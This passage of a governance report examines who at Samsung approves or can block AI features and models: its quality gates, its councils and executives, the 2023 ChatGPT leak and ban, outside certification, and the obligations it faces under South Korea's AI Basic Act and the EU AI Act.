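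But Samsung designed the system around hardware. The "new models" on the committee's agenda are almost certainly new phones, televisions and appliances, not AI models. The published list of other participants includes the heads of development, manufacturing and customer satisfaction in each Business. It doesn't name the AI Strategy Team or the AI Red Team, although it ends with "etc." Samsung says it trains its quality experts in subjects such as product reliability, failure analysis and battery safety, none of which would prepare someone to judge whether a model's answers are biased.

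A quality gate would therefore probably stop a feature that made a phone overheat, and might stop one that gave a false heart reading. A summariser that insulted people of one religion might get through unless someone told the reviewers about the problem. Employees can report quality issues through Samsung's Quality Management Advocate system, and an AI tester could presumably report a harmful answer as one.

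### Gauss as a tool for employees

None of Samsung's approval steps for products clearly applies when it gives Gauss to its own staff, since it isn't selling them anything. Samsung launched code.i, a coding assistant built on Gauss, in December 2023. Samsung (2024) says about 60% of the DX Division's software developers were using it within a year. The company also extended the Gauss Portal, its office chatbot, to overseas subsidiaries in April 2024. It doesn't say who approved these releases or what tests came first.

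Releasing code.i for staff use still carries risks for customers, because it helps write software for products. A security flaw in its suggestions could end up on a customer's phone. The developers' normal code reviews and security tests should catch some of these flaws, but these checks on the software are not a decision that the model was fit to use.

Samsung has disclosed more about how it adopted its competitors' models. Kim's *삼성전자, 챗GPT 업무에 쓴다…외부 AI 공식 도입* (2026), a report for the Korean outlet Newspim, describes a trial of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude with 2,500 employees in April and May 2026. Samsung then drew up usage rules that reflected employees' preferences and feedback, and limited access to staff who had completed security training. Gauss stayed in use alongside the outside models.

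The decision probably came from the leadership of the DX Division. Asia Today's *삼성전자, DX 부문 내달 외부 생성형 AI 업무 도입* reports Samsung's explanation that it was carrying out the AI vision that Tae Moon Roh, the head of DX, set out in his New Year address. This doesn't establish that Roh approved the decision, but a change of this size is unlikely to have gone ahead without his agreement.

The known conditions mostly concern data leaks, and some details may have remained open until just before employees got access. The Dong-A Ilbo reported on 10 June that Samsung was still discussing its agreements with suppliers, which were to include separate security protections. DX employees could use the services from 12 June, according to Nam. The Dong-A Ilbo report concerned the whole Samsung group, so DX may already have settled its own terms.

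In this episode, it is at least clear that a trial came first, then rules, then access. Samsung may have followed a similar order for Gauss, but it hasn't described one.

### A Samsung model inside a phone

Photo Ambient, a wallpaper that changes with the time and weather, is a documented use of a Samsung model in a phone. Samsung trained its own image models, shrank them to run on a device, and fine-tuned them for particular uses. For the wallpaper, it combined the image model with live data, so the picture can show snow when it is snowing outside. Samsung doesn't say whether this model belongs to the Gauss family.

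Samsung could have stopped at any of these steps, since someone had to accept the original model, the smaller version, the tuned version and the finished feature. Samsung explains the engineering but not who accepted the result. Most likely, Samsung Research handed over a model, the phone business built the wallpaper feature, and the phone then went through the quality gates with that feature on it. If so, the last people able to refuse the feature were reviewing a whole phone, and the wallpaper would have been a very small part of what they judged.

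An AI agent that acts for its user could do more harm than a wallpaper. In November 2026, IT之家 relayed a report from the technology site SammyGuru that the first beta of One UI 9.5, Samsung's phone software, contained the name of a model, Gauss 4 E2B. The name appeared in a component that supports agent functions. The report is based on code rather than an announcement, and a name in a beta doesn't prove that the model works or will ship.

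If the report is right, it shows why the definition of a release matters. A model can reach beta testers first, then buyers of a new phone, and later owners of older phones through an update. Samsung's three quality gates end with mass production, so they suit a new phone much better than an update to an older one. Samsung presumably tests updates before sending them out, but its published account of the gates doesn't cover them. A model that arrives by update could therefore need approval from different people than the same model on a new phone.

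### A supplier's model in a Galaxy feature

It isn't clear whether Samsung's safety process applies to a feature that runs on a Google model. In the framework, Samsung promises to assess "each AI model", which would include Google's, but it describes red-teaming as a search for threats in "our AI models", which might not.

If the process does apply, the developers have fewer ways to fix a problem, because they can't retrain Google's model. Replacing the model or dropping the feature could affect Samsung's commercial agreement with Google. A development team is unlikely to settle that alone, so the decision probably goes to senior managers in the phone Business or the division, though Samsung's documents don't confirm this.

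Samsung's Compliance Team must approve new contracts, so it presumably approved the company's agreement with Google, unless the agreement predates the rule. Samsung describes this step as an anti-corruption review, which would look for improper payments. There is no sign that the review covers how the model behaves.

Samsung doesn't name an approver in its other statements about suppliers' models either. Shin Baik, who heads Samsung's AI Platform Center, said in January 2026 that working with Google and Microsoft strengthens shared security research, Business Standard reported. Joint research may well make the models safer, but it is separate from deciding whether a particular model is good enough for a Galaxy phone. In small print from 2025 or earlier, Samsung declines to guarantee the accuracy or reliability of its AI features' output and says different terms may apply to third-party features.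 Those terms limit what Samsung promises its customers but don't show who reviewed the features.

After launch, a supplier can also update a model that runs on its own servers without Samsung releasing anything, so a review tied to Samsung's releases could miss the new version. Samsung may have a contractual right to advance notice or to test the update first, but it hasn't published any such terms.

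## How much power do the heads of divisions and businesses have over AI review?

Samsung's two Division Heads could probably get an AI feature released over a reviewer's objection, unless the objection reached the independent directors or the feature broke a law. Both are also CEOs and board members. The heads of the Businesses have less formal authority over review, but they run the products, and each has an AI Strategy Group in their organisation. This judgement is based on the organisation chart, because Samsung has published no case of a reviewer and an executive disagreeing about an AI product.

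### Who has a part in both products and review

| Post | Responsibility for products | Part in AI review |
|---|---|---|
| Head of a Business | Runs the product unit | Has an AI Strategy Group in the Business; sits on the Quality Innovation Committee |
| Head of Samsung Research | Develops Gauss | Samsung Research takes part in the AI Governance Council |
| Division Head and CEO | Runs the division | One of the two, or both, chairs the AI Strategy Council; both vote on the board |
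| Independent directors | None | Make up the Sustainability Committee and most of the board |
| Head of the Compliance Team | None | The team takes part in the AI Governance Council; its head attends board meetings |

Suppose the AI Governance Council finds a serious fault in a new Galaxy phone feature and passes it to the AI Strategy Council. If the head of DX chairs that council, as seems more likely, he would hear the objection while his own division waits to sell the phone. He may well delay it, but nobody at that meeting would outrank him, except perhaps the other CEO, who runs a different division.

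If one of the chip division's models had a fault, the same chair would have no product at stake, so he could judge the fault more freely. But Samsung says its two divisions operate independently, so he might have little power to make the chip division act.

The Quality Innovation Committee has a similar overlap, because the heads of the Businesses sit on it. If it covers only DX, as the Korean text suggests, they hold five of its eight seats. On any one product, four of those five heads have no launch at stake and could object, but knowing that their own products will come before the committee later may discourage them from doing so.

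Samsung presents the overlap between its executives and its board as a strength. In its 2026 sustainability report, it says the heads of the divisions and of major Businesses serve on the board "to practice responsible management", while the independent directors supply an objective view. This can encourage caution, because an executive who has to answer to the board for a harmful product can't easily blame a committee. But it only does so if the executive expects the directors to find out and ask about it.

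The description of the board is also out of date. Both CEOs ran a Business when Samsung wrote it, but neither has run one since November 2026. The person now in charge of Galaxy phones was not among the directors Samsung listed in March 2026, so his Division Head would have to answer for him on the board.

Lee Jae-yong, the executive chairman, wasn't on that list either. He has no stated role in AI review, but he has a lot of influence over how fast Samsung adopts AI.

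### The directors and the Compliance Team

In March 2026, the board's five independent directors could outvote its three executives. They also attend their committee meetings. Samsung's *Sustainability Committee* page records all six members at the time as present in October and November 2025, and Samsung counts five of six as present in July. But the independent directors don't work at Samsung, so they depend on someone inside to tell them if a model fails a test. AI appears on none of the committee's published agendas.

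The head of the Compliance Team could be that person. The team used to be part of the Legal Office and now reports directly to the CEO, according to Samsung's *Ethics*, an undated web page. This means no senior lawyer can hold back the team's concerns before they reach the CEO, but the team now answers to an executive who runs a division. Samsung doesn't say which of its two CEOs the team reports to, or whether it reports to both.

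The compliance team's access to the board partly makes up for this. The team reports the results of its risk inspections to the board at least once a year. Its head attends every meeting of the board and its Management Committee, so he or she doesn't need the CEO's permission to attend. But raising an AI fault there could mean contradicting the CEO in front of the other directors, and Samsung hasn't said who sets the compliance head's pay or who can dismiss him or her.

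Compliance staff also work inside each division, where they could hear of a problem early. They may see only some types of AI fault as their responsibility. The team's computer system for managing risk covers anti-corruption, fair trade, intellectual property, personal data, human rights and labour, and environmental safety. Harmful advice from an AI assistant doesn't clearly fit any of these categories.

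### What Samsung rewards its executives for

Samsung has included sustainability indicators in its evaluations of executives since 2021. The 2026 report lists cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, the switch to renewable energy, energy-efficient products, regulatory compliance and product accessibility, but not AI safety. The list may be incomplete, because Samsung introduces it with "include" and says it adapts the indicators to each executive's job. The head of Samsung Research, for example, could have an undisclosed AI safety indicator.

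Two of the listed indicators relate to AI. Accessibility is one of the promises in Samsung's AI ethics principles, and regulatory compliance would cover any legally binding AI rule. Neither would reward an executive for holding back a lawful feature that gives bad advice.

Samsung sets targets for supplier management and workplace safety, but it has published no comparable target for AI, such as the share of serious red-team findings that developers must fix before launch. Executives and ordinary staff in the departments responsible for suppliers have targets for audits and improvements, and Samsung ties their salaries and bonuses to the results. In April 2025 it made serious workplace accidents and injury rates key performance indicators, and it aims for zero serious accidents by 2030.

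A badly chosen target could make matters worse. If a Business head earned a larger bonus when testers found fewer faults, the easiest way to earn it would be to test less. Accident figures have the same problem, but an injury is harder to overlook than a fault nobody tested for. Samsung would do better to reward heads for fixing faults than for having a low count of them.

Samsung's public goals for AI are mostly about using more of it. In September 2025 the head of DX said the company would apply AI to 90% of its work by 2030, so that AI could make judgements and decisions on the spot, according to Financial News' *Samsung Electronics 'Two-Top' AI in the Forefront* (2025). When DX opened outside AI tools to its staff in June 2026, he spoke of productivity, execution and competitiveness, as The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics to Fully Adopt Generative AI in Operations* reports.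 Samsung hasn't said whether the 90% goal counts in anyone's evaluation, but managers in DX would almost certainly know what the head of the division wants even if it doesn't.

A Division Head also has reasons to care about safety, because a dangerous feature could lead to lawsuits, a recall or lost customers, which would hurt the division's results. But these costs are uncertain and come later, while a missed launch date affects the next quarter's sales.

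### Who decided whether staff could use ChatGPT?

The best-documented example of who makes decisions about AI at Samsung concerns tools the company bought or built for its employees. It shows which level of the company can allow an AI system and which can ban one, but not how Samsung reviews AI in its products.

The DS Division allowed its staff to use ChatGPT in early 2023. *Concerns turned into reality… As soon as Samsung Electronics unlocks ChatGPT*, a machine-translated Economist Korea article republished by the blogger Dissent (2023), reports that in less than 20 days employees had entered confidential material into ChatGPT. This included the contents of programs related to measuring equipment and to chip yield (the share of chips that work). Proteus Cyber's copy of the article, which has the same title, reports three incidents and says Samsung was considering an in-house AI service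 under the Innovation Center, a unit of DS.

Samsung first responded by limiting employees' ChatGPT questions to 1,024 bytes rather than banning the tool, and it considered disciplining those who shared company data, according to Dark Reading, a security news site. The limit is roughly 1,000 letters of English, or about a third as many Korean characters in the most common encoding. It would keep employees from pasting in a long program, but they could still type in a short secret.

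The ban seems to have come from DX, although the known leaks were in DS. Kim (2023), in *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools*, reports that DX notified its employees on 28 April 2023. Bloomberg's *Samsung Bans Generative AI Use by Staff After ChatGPT Data Leak* (2023) attributes the ban to Samsung Electronics as a whole, and names Google Bard and Bing as well as ChatGPT. The ban may have applied more widely than DX, or Bloomberg may have used the company's name for one of its divisions.

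Samsung's ban on AI chatbots covered company-owned computers, tablets and phones, according to *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak* (Jo, 2023). *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023) reports that an internal memo warned employees they could be fired for misusing ChatGPT.

Samsung then relied on its own tools. Samsung Research introduced Gauss in November 2023, and The Decoder, an AI news site, wrote that the leaks and the ban had probably led to it. The work had probably begun earlier, because six months is a short time to develop three models, though the leaks and the ban may have made it more urgent. DS had a separate tool, DS Assistant, which could analyse markets, translate, write code and draft documents. The head of DS at the time promoted it on LinkedIn in May 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kyung Kye-hyun Samsung Electronics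 President "Samsung AI, Just Beginning"*.

The push to readmit outside tools came from higher up. Lee Jae-yong called for AI in everything from research to support functions in his New Year's message for 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung bets on AI to reinvent how it works*. On 9 June the Samsung group announced that its affiliates would adopt ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and that each chief executive would directly oversee the use of AI in eight areas, including development, manufacturing and sales. Financial News reported that day that all 67 Samsung companies in South Korea were acting on Lee's instruction.

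DX had finished its trial of the tools by then, and had announced its plan on 26 May. So Lee probably set the direction, while DX's leaders chose the tools, the rules and the date.

Accounts conflict on when DS gained access to outside AI services, but in all of them the division kept to its own plan. On 11 June Nam reported that DS had no final schedule for these services. TechBriefly (2026) later wrote that DS had already been using Claude and that it opened ChatGPT on 12 June, the same day as DX. But on 22 June Han (2026) still wrote, in *SamsungElectronics Completes Rollout of 'OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Enterprise Versions'*, that the rollout was expected to reach DS. Perhaps only some DS teams had access.

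The security conditions were lighter than in 2023 but more specific, combining security training for users with planned protections in suppliers' contracts. OpenAI lists data protection, user and access management, and security controls among the features of the business version it supplies. The group also needed more staff to run such controls. *AI에게 일 맡기는 삼성…15개 계열사 보안 인력 확보전* (서, 2026) reported on 16 June that Samsung affiliates were recruiting security and governance staff because AI that carries out work itself could leak data or misuse its access rights. Some of that hiring may have begun before the tools became available, but the group was clearly still building up its security.

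No report on these decisions mentions an AI ethics body. That is unsurprising for 2023, since the AI Ethics Council may not have existed yet, but by 2026 both its successor and the AI Strategy Council existed. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Introduces External Generative AI In-House to "Strengthen Global Competitiveness"* reports that Samsung said it had carried out thorough verification and review, but the article describes a trial of usability, effectiveness and employees' preferences. It mentions no test for false or biased answers. Such answers could matter if, for example, a manager used one of the tools to compare job applicants.

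The AI Strategy Team may still have been involved, because planning AI strategy is its job and journalists seldom list internal committees. The lack of any mention of the ethics bodies is therefore weak evidence that they played no part. It is better evidence that Samsung saw the decision mainly as a matter of security and productivity.

The episode also shows that a product division can refuse AI tools. DX banned popular ones within weeks of leaks in another division, despite the inconvenience. However, the leaks threatened Samsung's own secrets, and the ban delayed no product. A Division Head who must choose between a launch date and a risk to customers faces a harder decision.

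### Should reviewers work inside the Business?

Reviewers close to a product know what it does, who uses it and what the developers plan to change next, so they can raise a problem while it is still easy to fix. A central team that first sees a feature a month before launch may find the same problem too late to do anything but add a warning message or delay the launch.

Some evidence from Samsung supports this approach. According to Jo, DS itself quickly found the three cases of misuse in 2023, though only after the data had left the company. The appliance Business widened the training data for its robot vacuum as it entered new regions, and in 2023 it became the first organisation in South Korea to obtain an AI management certificate. By contrast, the ban on outside tools reportedly led some employees to use AI on their own phones, which a reviewer working alongside them might have noticed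 sooner.

If the head of the Business decides the reviewer's pay and next post, the reviewer risks both by raising an objection that delays a flagship phone. Even without hiding anything, the reviewer may describe a fault as moderate instead of serious, or accept a filter that works only most of the time.

Samsung seems to be exposed to this problem. Under the AI Safety Framework, the development team chooses the remedy after a failed test. DX is under pressure to sell more expensive phones, and it uses AI features to help sell them. The group's plan of June 2026 may add to the problem, because it calls for a dedicated AI organisation in every affiliate to handle AI strategy, data governance and the management of models, according to The Korea Herald. Edaily, a Korean business news outlet, describes the chief executive as personally leading the effort. The staff responsible for spreading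 AI through the company would then also control part of the risk from it, and their boss would be the person leading its adoption.

There is no direct evidence that any of this has led Samsung to release an unsafe feature. There is also no published example of Samsung delaying or dropping an AI feature because a reviewer objected. Companies rarely announce such decisions, so the lack of examples is weak evidence either way.

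Samsung can combine the two arrangements, as it already does for privacy. Privacy officers in each Business carry out audits and training, while a chief privacy officer outside the Businesses leads the committee that sets policy. Product teams must use a checklist of privacy risks at each stage from planning to discontinuation, and dedicated lawyers review it. But the checklist for biased data in AI is a self-diagnosis, with no outside reviewer mentioned. Quality is handled much like privacy. Each Business has its own quality staff, but company-wide teams lead the approval gates.

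The AI Strategy Groups could be the Business side of such an arrangement, and the AI Strategy Team the central side. Samsung hasn't published the details that determine whether the groups can protect a reviewer who objects. The most important are who appoints the groups' members, who evaluates them, and whether they can take a dispute to the central team without the Business head's consent.

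## What outside checks apply to Samsung's review of its AI?

There is no public sign that any outside body has tested Gauss or must approve it before Samsung puts it in an ordinary phone feature. Certifiers have examined AI in home appliances, an outside committee monitors Samsung's compliance with the law, and South Korea and the European Union now have AI laws that apply to the company. The EU has the strongest powers but would mostly use them after a release.

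| Check | What it covers | Could it reveal an unsafe model? | Could it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Digital Appliances Business | Only indirectly, through weak procedures | No |
| Product certificates | Individual appliances and services | Yes, for the product tested | No |
| Samsung Compliance Committee | Samsung Electronics and other affiliates | Only if someone raises it | No known power |
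| Assurance of the sustainability report | The published report | Unlikely | No |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI offered in South Korea | Possibly, once investigations begin | Possibly, through a corrective order |
| EU AI Act | AI offered in the EU | Yes, for general-purpose models | Yes, in serious cases |

### Certificates for home appliances

The Korea Standards Association gave the Digital Appliances Business its AI management certificate in June 2023. The association assessed how the business managed security, fairness, transparency and the quality of its data and systems, from planning to disposal. A Samsung official told Asia Business Daily that the certificate mattered because it covered the whole management system, not just individual products. But an auditor of a management system mainly checks procedures. For a robot vacuum, the auditor might ask how staff look for recognition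 errors and whether they keep records, without running the vacuum.

The certificate predates the standard it names, ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023, six months after the award. The association must therefore have used a draft, or criteria based on one, but neither Samsung nor the newspaper says which text it used. A late draft would probably have contained most of the final requirements.

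The certificate may also no longer be valid. Management-system certificates normally last three years, so this one would have expired around June 2026. When Samsung updated its AI ethics page that month, it mentioned the 2023 award but not a renewal or an extension to phones or Gauss.

The standard applies to more than appliances. Samsung SDS (2024), the group's IT services company, announced its own certificate in August 2024, after an assessment that covered generative AI services such as FabriX and Brity Copilot. That certificate doesn't cover Samsung Electronics, which could seek a similar one for Gauss.

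Other certificates come closer to testing a product. The Korea Standards Association's AI+ scheme assesses software quality as well as management systems. Samsung's appliances held 12 AI+ certificates in July 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics System Air Conditioner Obtains 'AI+ Certification' from Korea Standards Association*. They held 17 in March 2026, according to Digital Today's *Samsung Electronics AI appliances win first AI Trust Mark in South Korea*. The Digital Today article also reports that Samsung's remote management service for appliances received an AI Trust Mark from Nemko, a Norwegian certifier that bases its assessments on the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001. The service predicts refrigerant leaks and detects refrigerator doors left slightly open, among other faults.

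An assessor could find a serious fault in such a service. But the public usually hears only about products that pass, and Samsung could sell a product without the certificate. Testing a leak detector also reveals little about whether Gauss gives dangerous advice.

### The Samsung Compliance Committee

The Samsung Compliance Committee, a body outside Samsung Electronics, monitors several Samsung companies. Samsung Group set it up in 2020, after a judge in Lee Jae-yong's bribery trial called for stronger compliance. It is separate from Samsung Electronics' own Compliance Team.

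At the committee's workshop on 10 November 2026, its chair, Lee Chan-hee, said AI brought companies a great opportunity but also legal and ethical risks, and called for a strategy to deal with those risks early. Compliance staff from Samsung SDS spoke about adopting AI, and those from Samsung Electronics spoke on "AI and compliance work", 황 reports. That title could refer to checking the company's AI or to using AI for compliance tasks. Committee members and staff also discussed practical problems and possible improvements.

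The committee says it will keep checking the companies' compliance and talking to their chief executives. A compliance officer worried about an AI product could therefore raise it with people who don't work for a Division Head. But 황 doesn't mention the committee inspecting AI models or having the power to delay a product. The committee may also see harmful advice from an assistant as outside its job if the advice is legal.

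### Assurance of the 2026 Sustainability Report

Samsung says that Anjin Deloitte, an accounting firm, verified the 2026 Sustainability Report under ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking information other than financial accounts. Samsung describes the scope as the process of making the report and the "information disclosed". It does not specify whether this includes the AI ethics chapter, so it is unconfirmed whether Deloitte checked that chapter.

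The report's outside assurance may have covered the AI chapter, because Samsung's index of its disclosures under the Global Reporting Initiative, a widely used reporting standard, cites the chapter's first page as an example of how the company puts its policies into practice. But it may not have, because AI is not among the report's eight material topics. Assurance firms often concentrate on those topics and on selected figures, and the chapter has few figures.

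Full coverage would still be a weak check on safety. Deloitte could accurately confirm that the AI Governance Council exists and that staff received training even if the council had approved a bad model.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers companies that develop AI and companies that offer products or services based on it, and Samsung does both. According to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, the Act's duties fall into three areas: safety for high-performance models, transparency for generative AI, and "high-impact" uses.

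The Act's **safety duties** apply only to models trained with a very large amount of computing power. Its Enforcement Decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ floating-point operations (individual calculations), alongside other criteria. In January 2026, the government believed that no model in South Korea or abroad met the criteria.

Samsung hasn't published the training compute of any Gauss model, but a rough calculation suggests that a phone model is nowhere near the threshold. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. If a phone model has 3 billion parameters, a size assumed here for illustration, reaching the threshold would take:

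10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 3 × 10⁹) ≈ 5.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens

That is about 370 times the 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train Llama 3. A server model such as Gauss2 Supreme could come closer, but there is no public evidence that Samsung has trained anything on that scale.

If a Samsung model qualified, the company would have to assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life and prepare for safety incidents. It would also have to submit the results to the science ministry, so officials would see the kind of results that Samsung doesn't publish.

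The duty to label AI-generated content already affects ordinary Galaxy features. Companies must clearly label generated images, video or audio that people could mistake for real, but can use invisible metadata for other generated content. *Could you be fined for AI content?* (Cho, 2026) explains that the duty falls on the company that provides the service, not on its users. Samsung therefore probably has to label realistic pictures from its photo editor even if a Google model produced them, because the customer gets the feature from Samsung.

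Companies still find the rules confusing. By September 2026, 212 of the 461 online enquiries to the government's help desk concerned transparency, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026). Outsiders can at least check for a visible label themselves, but the label shows only that AI made the picture, and a correctly labelled picture can still be abusive.

**High-impact uses.** The Act imposes extra duties on providers of AI that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in areas such as healthcare, medical devices, hiring, transport and education. They must tell users about the AI, manage its risks, protect users and arrange human oversight. Companies decide whether a service qualifies, and can ask the ministry if they are unsure. The ministry had received only about ten such requests by September 2026, the Seoul Shinmun reports.

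Samsung's health features are the most obvious candidates for high-impact status. Some of them, such as electrocardiograms on a watch, already need clearance from medical-device regulators, who can keep a feature off the market. General wellness advice may not require that clearance or carry the extra duties of high-impact status. In January, the government said no service in South Korea counted as high-impact, and suggested that highly automated vehicles might later.

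It is less clear whether the law covers AI that Samsung uses internally. In *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, 김 (2026) reports that Kang Ji-won, a lawyer, points out that a bank using its own AI to assess loans could claim that it provides customers with loans, not AI. She says the law should rule out this reading, but doesn't say the bank would be exempt. Samsung could make a similar argument if it used its own AI to screen job applicants.

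The same article reports a second gap, which matters for Samsung's work on robots and AI agents. Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly's research service, argues that the Act doesn't adequately divide responsibility between the developer of a model and the company operating it. His example is a model that was sound when supplied but became faulty after an update. If that happened to a Google model in a Galaxy phone, Google and Samsung could each blame the other.

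**Enforcement.** The government has promised a grace period of at least one year, so it should not investigate or penalise Samsung under the Act before 22 January 2027. It may extend the period, but as of November 2026 there was no sign that it would. Officials aim to revise the guidelines on high-impact AI in January 2027 and publish them by the middle of that year, so companies could face penalties before they have the new guidance.

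After the grace period, the ministry can order a company to correct a violation and fine it up to 30 million won if it ignores the order. Samsung earned that much operating profit every two seconds or so in the third quarter of 2026. The order would matter more than the fine, since Samsung is unlikely to defy its home government publicly over a phone feature.

A policy head at Amazon Web Services, which has its own interest in mild rules, presented this light approach as an example for other countries, according to 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*. But *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argued that the draft decree made the Act's regulatory functions largely symbolic. For Samsung's models, the criticism looks fair so far, because the strictest duties probably don't apply and nobody is enforcing the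 others yet. The government also approved AI ethics principles in August 2026, but they are voluntary and carry no penalties, Korea JoongAng Daily reports.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI law applies to companies that offer AI in the EU, wherever they are based. *The EU AI Act* (Kim, 2026), a lawyer's guide for Korean companies, opens with a Korean firm that had no European office but learned that its customer-service chatbot might violate the law. Samsung sells phones and appliances throughout the EU, so the law applies to it too.

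The EU AI Act's transparency duties and the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models took effect in August 2026, according to 이 and 남 (2026) in *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"*. Samsung must now make sure that European users know when they are talking to an AI such as Bixby, and its generative tools must mark their output. The article reports that Korean industry expects little extra effect because South Korea already has similar rules. That is plausible for labelling, but less so for general-purpose models, because the EU's thresholds are much lower.

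The European Commission treats about 10²³ training operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The hypothetical 3-billion-parameter phone model would reach that if trained on about 5.6 trillion tokens, which is a realistic amount. A Gauss model could therefore fall outside South Korea's safety duties and still count as general-purpose in the EU. Samsung would then have to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. It would have until August 2027 to do this for any model already on the EU market before August 2025.

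The EU imposes stricter duties on developers of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, which it presumes pose "systemic risk". These developers must test for severe risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. There is no public evidence that any Gauss model, including Gauss2 Supreme, reaches this threshold, though the threshold is only a tenth of South Korea's.

The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model itself, and ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales. Based on Samsung's 2025 sales, the largest possible fine would be about 10 trillion won, more than 300,000 times the South Korean maximum. A fine that size could change a launch decision, but the Commission doesn't approve models in advance and would probably look first at companies with more powerful models.

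Samsung doesn't appear to have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. It was not among the signatories the European Commission listed in August 2025. Its AI ethics page of June 2026 describes its part in AI summits and standards work but doesn't mention the code. It may have signed since then. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show in another way that it meets them.

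The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses. The law firm White & Case notes that the Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act in 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, including some medical devices. Until August 2028, a Samsung health feature that counts as a medical device must still satisfy the EU's medical-device rules, but it does not have to meet the AI Act's extra requirements on risk management and human oversight.
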